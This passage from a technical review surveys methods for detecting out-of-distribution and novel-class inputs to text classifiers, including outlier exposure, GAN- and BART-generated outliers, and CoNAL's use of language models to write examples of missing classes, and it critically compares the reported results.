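| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis, no fine-tuning | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, no fine-tuning | 92.7% | 78.7% |

To find out what fine-tuning had removed, Chen and colleagues trained small probes on RoBERTa's vectors to predict a text's length and whether two of its words had been swapped. As fine-tuning on short film reviews continued, the probes became less accurate and detection of long film reviews got worse. Losing information about length would hurt detection, because the long reviews averaged 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so length alone would have separated them. Training methods designed to preserve the original features helped only partly.

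In the fine-tuned rows, distances scored 11 to 12 points higher than MaxProb on novel classes, even though both came from the same kind of network. Much of the evidence that a text belonged to a new class was therefore still in the features after fine-tuning, but it did not reach the softmax output. On this evidence, normalisation explains the overconfidence on the hotel story better than lost features do.

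### A theory of the lost features

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why fine-tuning removes information about the domain. They assume that an input consists of domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, which are independent of each other, and that all training data come from one domain. They also assume that training finds a representation $z$ that retains everything needed to predict the label $y$ and minimises

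$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y).$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The first term penalises the representation for storing information about the input, and the second rewards it for predicting the label. Storing one bit about the domain would incur a penalty of at least one bit without helping to predict the label, because the domain is the same for every training example. At the minimum, $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so the representation contains no information about the domain.

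Yang and colleagues experimented only on images. They used 11 single-domain collections, such as satellite photographs and microscope images of colon tissue, and held out a third of the classes in each. Excluding one unusual collection, MaxProb from a fine-tuned network accepted 61.8% of images from held-out classes and 38.9% of images from other domains at the usual 95% threshold. Nearest-neighbour distances from a different network, pre-trained but not fine-tuned, accepted 79.7% and 0.9% respectively. The ranking of the two methods reversed between held-out classes and other domains, as it did with RoBERTa. Using the pre-trained network to filter out other domains and the fine-tuned one to judge the remaining images reduced acceptance of other domains to 2.5%, while 64.3% of images from held-out classes were still accepted.

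These results fit the theory but don't confirm its strongest claim. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which has no explicit penalty for storing information, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may compress only partially. They inferred mutual information from how well each network detected foreign images, rather than measuring it directly. Their results also suggest that some domain information survived. When they replaced MaxProb with the Mahalanobis distance in the same fine-tuned network, it accepted only 16.2% of images from other domains, which would be hard to explain if the features contained nothing about the domain.

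The theory also has little bearing on near-OOD inputs. A business story shares its domain features with the known stories, so keeping those features wouldn't help detect it. In the image experiments, adding the domain filter barely changed detection of held-out classes.

### Larger language models

RoBERTa dates from 2019, and its features may be a poor guide to those of current models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar findings for large language models. They detect out-of-distribution text well without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on in-distribution text can improve their detection further.

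The most direct recent evidence comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They simplified the Mahalanobis distance to use a single average over all familiar texts and no class labels, then tested it on CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some outside its supported functions. Without fine-tuning, the AUROC was 79.1% with BERT's features and 85.6%, 86.7% and 90.3% with three increasingly large versions of Qwen3, a more recent language model. The best version of BERT adapted to the familiar requests reached 82.1%.

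This weakens the conclusion that features need fine-tuning before they can reveal novel classes, which may have been true mainly of smaller models. The conclusion could still hold, because Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune Qwen3 for comparison, and the adapted BERT had not learned from class labels. Larger models also did not always score higher. When the familiar data were film reviews and the unfamiliar data came from other collections, BERT scored 96.5% and the largest Qwen3 model 95.1%.

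Research on detecting AI-written text provides some indirect evidence about what fine-tuning adds. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) tested detectors on text from language models they had not seen in training. A simple linear classifier on a network's original features had an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 83.1% for the fully fine-tuned detector. The part of the detector's signal that fine-tuning had newly created scored only 55% to 60% on unseen language models when isolated. The task is different, since these detectors always answer and the two classes stay the same. But like the example of the image classifier that had never needed to tell cats from dogs, the result suggests that features learned for one set of distinctions may be of little use for another.

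## How was the problem tackled before language models could write the examples?

A fine-tuned classifier's softmax output has no option for "none of these", and its training data contain no examples of inputs outside the known classes. Before 2022, some researchers used only the known classes and changed how the classifier trains or how it calculates confidence. Others added outliers to the training data, at first taken from unrelated text and later constructed for the purpose. The two approaches overlapped in time. Both worked best on text from another domain, while novel classes within the same domain remained difficult.

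### Confidence from the raw logits

The softmax discards the size of the total that it divides by. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the total itself as the measure of confidence. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and abstain when it is high. The hotel story had logits of 1, −1 and 3, so the exponentials sum to 23.17 and the energy is −3.14. Another story with logits of 6, 4 and 8 would have the same MaxProb, 86.7%, but an energy of −8.14. With an energy threshold between the two, the classifier would answer on that story and abstain on the hotel story.

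This score works on any trained classifier without further training. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an image classifier gave a familiar photograph and a foreign picture of a house number nearly the same MaxProb (1.00 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). Across six collections of foreign images, switching from MaxProb to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%.

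Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, because cross-entropy pushes up the logit of the correct class. This isn't guaranteed, because cross-entropy doesn't control the overall level of the logits. The score has been less useful on text. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, measured its average AUROC on RoBERTa classifiers at 94.0%, against 94.1% for MaxProb. Energy lowered the FPR95 from 30.5% to 15.8% for a newsgroup classifier, but raised it from 40.6% to 49.5% for a classifier of long film reviews.

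Researchers are still developing such scores, at least for images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, adds one based on curvature. But a score can use only the information that the trained network retains, so other researchers changed the training.

### Tighter clusters

Zhou and colleagues wanted each known class to form a compact cluster, so that a distance score could detect a text from an unseen class because it fell outside all the clusters. They added a contrastive loss to cross-entropy and compared two versions. One was the standard supervised version, which pulls together texts that share a label but has very little effect once the classes are reasonably well separated.

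Their own version penalises the squared distance between texts of the same class. It also penalises two texts of different classes if their squared distance is below a margin, which is the largest same-class squared distance in the current batch. Suppose the margin is 4, the squared distance between the two most distant Sports stories. A Sports story and a World story at a squared distance of 3 then incur a penalty of 1, and at 5 they incur none.

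Combined with the Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss reduced the average FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7% when the foreign texts came from other tasks. The standard contrastive loss increased it to 10.5%. (Xu and colleagues nevertheless chose the standard version as a baseline, because it did best in their own tests.) Zhou and colleagues then held out one class at a time from a set of questions and a set of newsgroup posts, with these AUROCs:

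| Training and score | Texts from other tasks | Held-out question type | Held-out newsgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MaxProb | 94.1% | 73.7% | 76.4% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 98.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Margin loss, MaxProb | 93.0% | 64.1% | 74.6% |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 76.6% | 78.5% |

Detection was close to perfect for other tasks, but no method reached 80% on a held-out class. Compact clusters leave more empty space between the known classes, but the training does nothing to place a new class in that space.

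### Leaving out one class at a time

The known classes can also serve as practice outliers for one another. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *kFolden*, train one model per known class and hide that class from it. For the news classifier, one model learns to tell Sports from Sci/Tech and also trains on World stories, for which its target is 50% each. The loss for the model that leaves out class $i$ is

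$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

where the first term is cross-entropy on the visible classes. The second measures how far the model's output on the hidden class is from equal probabilities, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

At test time, each model gives its hidden class a probability of zero, and kFolden averages the outputs. If the three models are perfectly trained, two of them give a Sports story 100% for Sports, and the third, trained without Sports, gives World and Sci/Tech 50% each. The average is 66.7% for Sports and 16.7% for each of the others. If each model splits its probability evenly between its two known classes for the hotel story, every class averages 33.3%. A threshold of 50% would then separate the two stories.

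The measured gains were much smaller. With seven Reuters topics known and three unseen, kFolden raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 67.4% to 69.7%, but averaging seven ordinary RoBERTa classifiers gave 69.3%, so most of the improvement came from using several models, not from hiding classes. On two tests with the four AGNews classes known and other news categories unseen, kFolden beat an ordinary ensemble of the same size by 0.5 and 0.8 points.

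kFolden needs one network per class, so it would need 150 for CLINC150, the collection of assistant requests mentioned earlier, which has 150 supported intents. It also can't work with only two classes, because each network would have a single label left and would always give it 100% probability. Yet the paper reports an improvement with two known Reuters topics, which the method as described couldn't have produced.

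Every practice outlier also belongs to a known class, so a model that has learned to be undecided about World stories won't necessarily be undecided about business stories. Li and colleagues accept this limit to avoid using external data, which takes effort to collect and gives different results depending on which part a researcher picks.

### Boundaries and calibrators

Other methods left the trained classifier alone and added a separate test for whether to accept its answer. Zhang, Xu and Lin's adaptive decision boundary method (2021) draws a sphere around each known class and rejects any text that falls outside every sphere. According to *ODIST* (Shu, Benajiba and colleagues, 2021), the method passes the training examples through the classifier, finds the centre of each class's vectors, and then learns a radius for each class. A class with widely varied examples can therefore have a larger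 sphere than a narrow class, which a single distance threshold doesn't allow.

Shu and colleagues considered this the best existing method. Like any distance score, however, it can use only the features the classifier has learned. In their example, a fruit classifier trained only on red cherries and yellow bananas has no feature for the blue of a blueberry.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model, called a calibrator, to predict whether a question-answering model's answers were right. They trained it partly on examples from outside the original training data, which provide information that the known classes can't. In a later paper on Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning (CoNAL), Xu and colleagues note that calibrators are usually smaller than the classifiers they assess. They preferred to train the classifier itself on outliers,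 because its greater capacity lets it learn more from them.

### Outliers from unrelated text

The standard way to train a classifier on outliers is Outlier Exposure (OE), introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It keeps the usual loss on training examples and adds a second term for outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Big]$$

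$D_{\text{in}}$ is the labelled training data, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of outliers, $K$ is the number of known classes and $\lambda$ is a weight, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich set to 1 for text. The second term is smallest when all classes have equal probabilities, and with three classes its minimum is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If the hotel story were among the outliers, its probabilities of 11.7%, 1.6% and 86.7% would make the term 2.14, so training would push them towards 33.3% each.

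No one knows in advance which outliers a classifier will meet, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained on unrelated text and hoped that this would help the classifier detect other outliers too. They used individual sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first trained small recurrent networks on three classification tasks, then trained them for two more epochs with outlier exposure and tested them on outliers from other collections. The average AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup posts, from 82.1% to 99.3% for questions and from 61.6% to 89.3% for film reviews.

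The choice of unrelated text made little difference in one test, where replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the film-review result from 89.3% to 90.1%. Variety mattered more. For an image classifier, increasing the number of outlier classes used in training from 10 to 30 raised the precision-based area from 78.5% to 85.1%, but going to 50 added only 0.2 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that text outliers worked better after processing that made them more like the training data. Without it, the network could use an easy clue to spot them. This is a serious problem for novel classes. A classifier that learns to be unsure about encyclopedia sentences may have learned only to recognise Wikipedia's style, which wouldn't help with the hotel story because it is written in the same style as every other news story. Xu and colleagues similarly object that outliers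 from a separate dataset aren't plausible examples of what a new class would look like.

Better outliers are hard to find, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that someone has to scrape, curate or download them. For a news classifier, they would also have to check that no collected story belonged to a known class.

### Generating utterances with adversarial networks

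Artificial outliers could be closer to the training data, but the early results were discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. An image classifier's AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6% with outliers from a GAN, compared with 97.2% when the outliers were real images. They didn't try this on text because their type of GAN couldn't generate text reliably.

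One obstacle is that a generator improves by making small adjustments to its output, and words can't be adjusted slightly. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) got around this by generating codes that a decoder turns into sentences. The paper deals with voice assistants and gives the example of a user who says "Turn on the Bluetooth please" to a phone without Bluetooth. The assistant may accept the request with high confidence because it was trained on many others of the form "Turn on … please".

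Their system has four main parts:

- An autoencoder compresses each known utterance into a list of numbers, its code, and reconstructs the utterance from that code.
- A generator turns random noise into new codes.
- A discriminator tries to tell the new codes from real ones, which pushes the generator towards codes that decode into realistic requests.
- An auxiliary classifier predicts the intent of each decoded utterance, and the generator learns to make its prediction as uncertain as possible.

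Zheng and colleagues replace each generated word with a weighted average of all possible words so that gradients from the auxiliary classifier can reach the generator. They then train the real intent classifier on the generated utterances, with a loss term that, like OE's, favours equal probabilities across the intents.

They tested the method on CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Samsung's assistant Bixby. For Bixby, the unseen inputs were either held-out intents or a separate set of chitchat and nonsense. The AUROCs were:

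| Outliers used in training | CLINC150 | Bixby, held-out intents | Bixby, chitchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Known requests with random word changes | 94.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Generated utterances | 95.4% | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Generated with help from unlabelled requests | 95.8% | 75.9% | 98.6% |
| Unlabelled requests themselves | 93.5% | 33.7% | 92.8% |

Generated utterances added ten points on chitchat but only about one on held-out intents, which more closely resemble a novel class. The last row shows the result of using unlabelled Bixby requests as outliers. These came from user logs, so many were for supported functions, and training on them pushed detection of held-out intents far below chance.

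The small gain on held-out intents may come from how the system defines an outlier. The generator looks for utterances that the auxiliary classifier can't classify, and the auxiliary classifier has the same design as the one the system is meant to improve. An ordinary classifier would therefore tend to have low confidence on these utterances already. The hotel story, by contrast, is dangerous because an ordinary classifier gives it 86.7% confidence.

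In *OodGAN*, Marek, Auvray and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the CLINC150 result but got an AUROC of 88.8% instead of 95.4%. They attribute the gap to the autoencoder, which in their version reconstructed only 0.37% of words correctly. Accuracy that low could equally mean a fault in their version, which they wrote from the paper's description because no code was public.

OodGAN, Marek and colleagues' own system, has no autoencoder and writes sentences word by word. It uses reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished sentence. The discriminator gives higher scores to realistic sentences, and an intent classifier gives higher scores to sentences it can't confidently assign to a known intent. When the two scores were added, the generator sometimes produced a single sentence over and over, so Marek and colleagues alternated between the scores instead. They also filtered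 out duplicates and sentences too similar to known requests.

OodGAN worked well on ROSTD, a set of requests about alarms, reminders and the weather, plus outliers that look nothing like them. FPR95, in the version that counts wrongly flagged known requests, fell from 8.1% without outliers to 2.6%. On CLINC150, where known and unknown requests share the same patterns, it fell only from 28.1% to 26.1%, a relative improvement of 7%. The paper's headline figure of 28% for CLINC150 compares OodGAN with the failed reproduction, which did worse than using no outliers.

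The sentences suggest why. One reads "Do I need to pack to Galway this umbrella" and another contains the phrase "4pm and Game of Thrones alarm". These are scrambled weather and alarm requests, and hardly anything in them resembles a function a user might expect the assistant to have.

### Starting from a few real outliers

In *GOLD*, Chen and Yu (2021) argued that outliers shouldn't be built from known requests, because real outliers come from a different distribution. They start with a small seed set of real outliers, 1% as many as the known training examples. For each seed, they search another dataset for similar sentences. For example, "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?" retrieves "Will it rain that day?" They then replace one of the user's turns in the seed conversation with the retrieved sentence. They keep the result if at least two of three existing detectors classify it as an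 outlier.

This raised the AUROC on STAR, a set of conversations with an assistant, from 80.0% for the best method without outliers to 86.8%. On ROSTD, GOLD had an FPR95 of 0.17%, compared with OodGAN's 2.6%. That comparison favours GOLD because it had about 300 real outliers from ROSTD. The sentences it searched also included out-of-scope requests from CLINC150.

GOLD depends heavily on its seeds. When Chen and Yu halved the seed set and retrieved twice as many sentences per seed, the score on STAR fell from 38.9% to 19.8%. (They label these scores AUROC, but the values match their precision-based areas.) Close paraphrases of the seeds worked worse than looser matches, while sentences from a medical question collection were too remote to help much. The most useful outliers were close to the limit of what the assistant could handle.

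Chen and Yu criticise earlier methods, including the calibrator of Kamath, Jia and Liang, for assuming an impractically large supply of outliers. Three hundred outliers is a much more reasonable number, but a company launching a new classifier may have none. Any it does have will represent only the new classes that have already appeared.

### ODIST, step by step

ODIST needs no real outliers. It uses BART, a pre-trained language model that can fill in a missing stretch of text, to write part of each sentence. Shu and colleagues illustrate the method with the request "can you make a reservation at the restaurant for tomorrow?" from the class "restaurant reservation".

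1. **Chunk.** A program splits the sentence into "can you", "make a reservation", "at the restaurant" and "for tomorrow?"
2. **Mask.** It hides one chunk at a time, which gives four incomplete sentences.
3. **Refill.** BART proposes three ways to complete each one, making twelve candidates. With "at the restaurant" hidden, one proposal is a reservation "at the hotel" and another is a reservation "in advance". With "make a reservation" hidden, one proposal is "can you please set up a table at the restaurant".
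4. **Keep contradictions.** A second version of BART, fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate, compares each candidate with the original. ODIST keeps only the candidates that contradict it.

The last step is necessary because most refills don't change the class. Setting up a table is still a restaurant reservation, and Shu and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the candidates in this example are real outliers. Contradiction is an imperfect test, however, because a reservation for Friday contradicts one for tomorrow but belongs to the same class. The filter also compares each candidate only with the original sentence, so if the assistant can book hotels too, the hotel request would be wrongly labelled as an outlier.

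ODIST then trains a classifier with one extra class for all the outliers and adds adaptive decision boundaries. It rejects a text if the classifier assigns it to the extra class or if the text lies outside every boundary. Shu and colleagues evaluated ODIST by its F1 score on unseen classes, which combines precision with recall, the share of unseen inputs that the classifier rejects. On Banking, a set of customer queries in 77 classes, they treated a quarter of the classes as known. ODIST scored 87.11, compared with 84.56 for adaptive boundaries alone. It also scored higher on two other datasets and with larger shares of known classes.

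The F1 score of 87.11 is only slightly higher than the 85.9 a program would get by rejecting every query. That baseline is high because there are 19 known classes and 58 unseen ones, and about three-quarters of the test queries belong to the unseen classes. Accuracy over all the queries is a better guide, and it rose from 78.9% to 81.7%. The standard deviation between runs was about 2 points for the F1 score and 1.4 for accuracy.

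The generated sentences were not enough on their own to catch most unseen queries. In an ablation that removed the decision boundaries, ODIST rejected a query only if the classifier put it in the extra class. Recall on Banking fell from 80.51% to 8.28%, meaning it missed about eleven in twelve unseen queries. Precision stayed at about 95%, so nearly everything it rejected was unseen. Recall without the boundaries was 37.5% on CLINC150 and 19.0% on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site.

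Shu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Replacing one chunk of a banking query usually produces another query about nearly the same thing, and a classifier can learn to recognise these variants without learning anything about the other 58 classes. Replacing chunks still worked better than cruder edits. On CLINC150, recall was 7.3% when the outliers were known requests with half their words deleted, and 5.0% when half the words were reordered.

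### Was CoNAL the first to generate novel examples?

Xu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to generate novel examples for open-set text classification. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Zheng and colleagues had generated outlier utterances three years earlier for a classifier that had to label known intents and reject unknown ones. OodGAN did the same in 2021. ODIST, also from 2021, is a closer precedent because it uses a pre-trained language model to write the new text, for a task its paper calls open-world classification. GOLD is a weaker precedent because it recombines existing sentences and needs real outliers.

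Xu and colleagues' review of open-set text classification doesn't mention OodGAN, GOLD or ODIST. They seem to treat recognising a user's intent as a separate task, which could justify the omission, because they cite Zheng and colleagues among work that focuses on intents. But they describe one of their four datasets, TREC-10, as a question intent detection dataset, and ODIST was tested on Stack Overflow topics as well as intents.

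The claim is more defensible if "novel examples" means examples of particular new classes. All the earlier generators started from known text and changed a code, a word or a chunk. They treated a sentence as an outlier if it fitted no known class or contradicted the original, but none of them specified which class it should belong to. Xu and colleagues object that changing even a single token can alter a text's meaning unpredictably, so such edits offer little control over the resulting sentence.

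CoNAL first generates the name of a missing class and then generates an example of it. Given the classes World, Sports and Sci/Tech, a language model can suggest other newspaper sections. A story written for one of them can keep the style of the training data while covering a subject that editing a football report would not produce. Xu and colleagues credit earlier work for both steps. Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) generated the names of new classes but gave them directly to an image classifier, and Kumar and colleagues generated text from the names of known classes. CoNAL was new in combining the two steps, so that the names of missing classes determined what the classifier trained on.

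## How does a language model write examples of a class the classifier lacks?

In CoNAL, Xu and colleagues call the generation step Novelty Prompting. Each generated text should be plausible, meaning it resembles the training data, and semantically novel, meaning it belongs to no known class. But when Xu and colleagues checked a sample of generated news stories by hand, about half belonged to classes the classifier already had.

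### Why an outlier needs both properties

Text from an unrelated source, such as the Wikipedia sentences used in Outlier Exposure, is usually novel but not plausible. Shuffling the words of a football report produces text closer to the training data because it keeps the sports vocabulary, but it adds no new subject, and the classifier can learn to detect the broken word order. Xu and colleagues make the same objection to methods that blend two training examples into one.

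Some researchers still combine outliers that each have only one of the two properties. *DROID* (2025) trains a detector of requests that an assistant doesn't support, using roughly equal numbers of open-domain texts and artificial points that lie between the feature vectors of two known classes. This takes little compute because it requires no language model. But the open-domain texts don't resemble the requests, and the artificial points don't represent any new kind of request.

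### From three labels to 100,000 stories

When Business is the missing class, Xu and colleagues give GPT-3, a large language model, the instruction "Generate a diverse list of news genres", followed by a list that starts with World, Sports and Sci/Tech and ends with a comma. GPT-3 continues the list with further genres, such as weather. They run the prompt five times and pool the results because a single list tended to stay within a narrow group of subjects. The only manual work is writing an instruction for each dataset and spelling out abbreviated labels, such as changing LOC to "Location".

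Two filters then shorten the list. One removes the name of the true missing class, in this case Business, so the experiment doesn't give away the answer. The other uses an online thesaurus to remove synonyms of known labels. In Emotion, a collection of tweets sorted by feeling, this filter removes "happiness" if "joy" is a known class. The thesaurus removed about a fifth of the labels for Emotion and for TREC-10, a collection of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. It removed only 2% for AGNews, where genres can overlap without being synonyms.

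GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, then writes the stories. Its prompt starts with the instruction "Given a label, generate a corresponding example", followed by one randomly chosen training story from each known class, with its label. The prompt ends with a random label from the new list. GPT-J takes the style from the real stories and the subject from this final label. In one of the paper's prompts, where Sci/Tech is the missing class, the real stories are the hotel story from Business, a Sports story about the football Hall of Fame and a World story about Afghan elections, and the final label is "entertainment".

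Xu and colleagues repeat this until they have 100,000 examples, which takes several hours on one graphics processor. The relation dataset TACRED takes many more attempts because each sentence must mark exactly one subject and one object. Roughly 90% of GPT-J's output failed this test, so 100,000 usable sentences would take about a million attempts.

With Business missing, the language model used the label "weather" to write a story that begins "Snowstorm Blasts Northeast". It reads like news and has nothing to do with sport or technology, although an editor might file a severe storm under World. With Sci/Tech missing, the model used the label "technology" to write "Yahoo Japan to buy a majority stake in Nikkei Corp". This is a business story, and Business was a known class in that experiment, so training on it as an outlier teaches the classifier to be less confident when it correctly predicts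 Business.

### How much of the output is novel?

Xu and colleagues sorted the generated labels by hand after filtering. They counted a label as implausible if it didn't fit the dataset at all, such as "ology" for a news genre.

| Dataset | Novel labels | Labels for a known class | Implausible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 81.7% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| Emotion | 83.9% | 11.1% | 5.1% |
| TACRED | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
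| TREC-10 | 40.0% | 52.2% | 7.8% |

Results on TREC-10 are poor because its classes are broad. Its "entity" class includes questions about any object or event, so a label can have a new name and still belong to that class. Checking a thesaurus for synonyms doesn't catch such labels, because they name subcategories of the class.

They also read 100 generated stories for each of the four choices of missing class in AGNews. On average, 41.3% of the stories were novel, 50.5% belonged to known classes, and about 8% were implausible. Only 3.3% of the labels named a known class, so most of the noise on AGNews arises when GPT-J writes the stories. Even if every novel story came from a novel label, GPT-J would have turned novel labels into novel stories only about half the time (41.3 / 81.7). On TREC-10, by contrast, much of the noise is already in the labels.

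Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-J copies the format easily but has difficulty following an unfamiliar label. For example, with Business missing, the label "relationships" produced an item about the swimmer Michael Phelps moving house with his wife while finishing his Olympic career, which could easily pass as Sports. The real stories in the prompt all come from known classes, which may steer GPT-J toward those classes. The breadth of the classes probably contributes too, since a story about politics or crime could fit under World even if GPT-J followed its label well.

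The labels still help. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-J the same kind of real stories without labels and asked only for a news headline, just 26% of the results were novel.

People also find this task difficult. To build the CLINC150 collection of assistant requests, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid crowd workers to write requests that the assistant didn't support. Only about 69% were really unsupported, and identifying the rest required expert knowledge of all 150 supported intents. The 69% isn't directly comparable with GPT-J's 41.3%, because four broad news genres cover most of the news, while 150 narrow intents leave many requests uncovered. Still, it suggests that any large set of outliers needs either careful checking or a training method that tolerates mistakes.

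Xu and colleagues designed CoNAL's training loss so that generated "outliers" that belong to known classes would do little damage. If the AGNews sample is representative, about 50,000 of the 100,000 outliers for that dataset are stories of this kind.

### Did the language models already know the answer?

AGNews and the other datasets were public before GPT-3 and GPT-J existed, so the models may have been trained on them. A generator that had memorized the test data could produce unrealistically good outliers. Xu and colleagues checked for copying by counting how many short runs of words in the generated texts also occur in the test set. As a baseline, they did the same for real texts from the missing class that were not in the test set.

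For AGNews, 1.3% of seven-word runs in the generated stories also appeared in the test set, compared with 6.7% for the real stories. The generated texts had less overlap on all four datasets, for runs of every length from two to seven words. Wholesale copying is therefore very unlikely, but paraphrases and occasional copies remain possible, since the average could be 1.3% even if one story in a hundred were a complete copy. The comparison with real stories is also lenient because news stories from the same source share many stock phrases.

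Removing the true label addresses a different risk, namely that the experiment asks GPT-J for the test class by name. Xu and colleagues point out that a developer would be glad if GPT-3 guessed the right class, so removing it probably makes the method look worse than it would be in practice. This is a reasonable argument, but the removal is less strict than it sounds:

- **Close equivalents survive.** "Technology" stayed on the list when Sci/Tech was missing, and "despair" and "disappointment" stayed when sadness was missing from Emotion.
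- **Other labels can lead to the missing class.** With Sci/Tech missing, the label "lifestyle" produced a story about a new Apple iPhone.

A larger limitation is that the missing classes are all familiar categories. Business news and sad tweets were common on the web before these models existed, so the experiments test whether a language model can name an ordinary class that someone left out. News about COVID-19 would be a harder case, because a model trained on text from before December 2019 couldn't have named the disease. But it could have generated the label "health", and stories written for that label might have been close enough to help the classifier abstain.

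### Smaller generators and fewer examples

Novelty Prompting doesn't depend on GPT-3. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-J to generate the labels too, its label lists were shorter and noisier, so they ran the prompt 100 times instead of five and discarded any label containing punctuation. The final classifier's AUAC stayed within 0.1 points of the GPT-3 result on three datasets and fell from 90.5% to 89.8% on AGNews.

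Xu and colleagues also tried models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters to generate the examples. Larger models generally gave better results, but classifiers trained on examples from any of them beat ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's introduction qualifies this, saying that on some datasets only a sufficiently large model generates useful examples. The smallest model, GPT-Neo, was competitive with a version of GPT-2 about five times its size, which they attribute to GPT-Neo's larger training corpus. Size mattered least on the Emotion dataset, where a tweet can simply name the feeling.

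Abbas and colleagues, who use separate prompts for near-OOD and far-OOD text, found a similarly modest effect with newer models. When they trained a toxic-comment classifier on text from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 instead of the 70-billion one, the FPR95 rose from 10.2% to 13.6% on film reviews and stayed at zero on mathematics problems.

A classifier can improve with far fewer than 100,000 generated examples. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 were enough to improve the AUAC on all four datasets, and most datasets needed far fewer. At the rate of 41.3%, only about 400 of 1,000 AGNews examples would be novel stories. A developer could plausibly read 1,000 examples and delete the bad ones, which would be impractical with 100,000.

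### Do newer models follow the label better?

GPT-J dates from 2021, and newer models follow instructions much better. If half of GPT-J's stories missed their subject, a newer model might avoid most of those errors. Recent checks of synthetic text support this, although none repeats the AGNews audit. *LentEx* (2026) manually reviewed 2,000 synthetic examples for an entity-extraction task and found that 98% matched the requested type of text and 91.5% had correct labels.

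Language models are less reliable at expressing finer attributes, such as sentiment. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studied synthetic course reviews that were supposed to express a given sentiment about a given aspect. Human readers usually found the requested aspect, but their agreement with the requested sentiment was only 0.38. If the same holds for outliers, newer models should be better at writing about a missing news genre than at expressing a missing emotion.

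Checking the generated texts also helps. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared plain prompting with a process that includes verification steps, using Qwen2.5 as the generator in both. The verified texts kept their intended labels far more often, according to an automatic judge. Novelty Prompting could add a similar step by asking a second model whether each story fits a known class and discarding those that do. This could remove many of the 50.5%, but not the cases where the classes are ambiguous.

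### Is newer synthetic text too uniform?

Accurate labels are of limited use if the stories are all alike. ODIST's outliers had the same weakness. Several recent studies have found that newer models produce repetitive text, although they differ on how serious this is.

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, gave GPT-5-mini the same prompt 200 times with no record of its earlier answers. In the last 50 rounds, 4% of packaging concepts and 34% of exam questions were near-duplicates of ideas from the first 50. They reduced repetition by storing accepted ideas, rejecting close matches and changing the prompt each round to steer the model towards neglected topics. They report a repetition rate of zero with this method, partly because the filter rejects ideas at the same similarity threshold that defines a duplicate.

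Novelty Prompting is prone to this problem mainly when it generates labels, because that prompt never changes. Each story prompt has a new label and new real examples. A simple improvement would be to list the labels found so far in the label prompt and ask for different ones.

Using several models might also help. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and also give answers similar to one another's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the comparison to 23 models and 13 languages and found that model answers were more alike than human answers in every language. The average similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model and 0.750 for answers from different models, so switching models gives more variety than asking the same model again.

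*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original study overstated the effect. That study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would naturally be less alike. Some excess similarity remained under a fairer comparison, but changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. This is encouraging for Novelty Prompting, where changing the prompt is easy. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, is a riskier way to get variety because it can make labels less accurate (*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, 2025).

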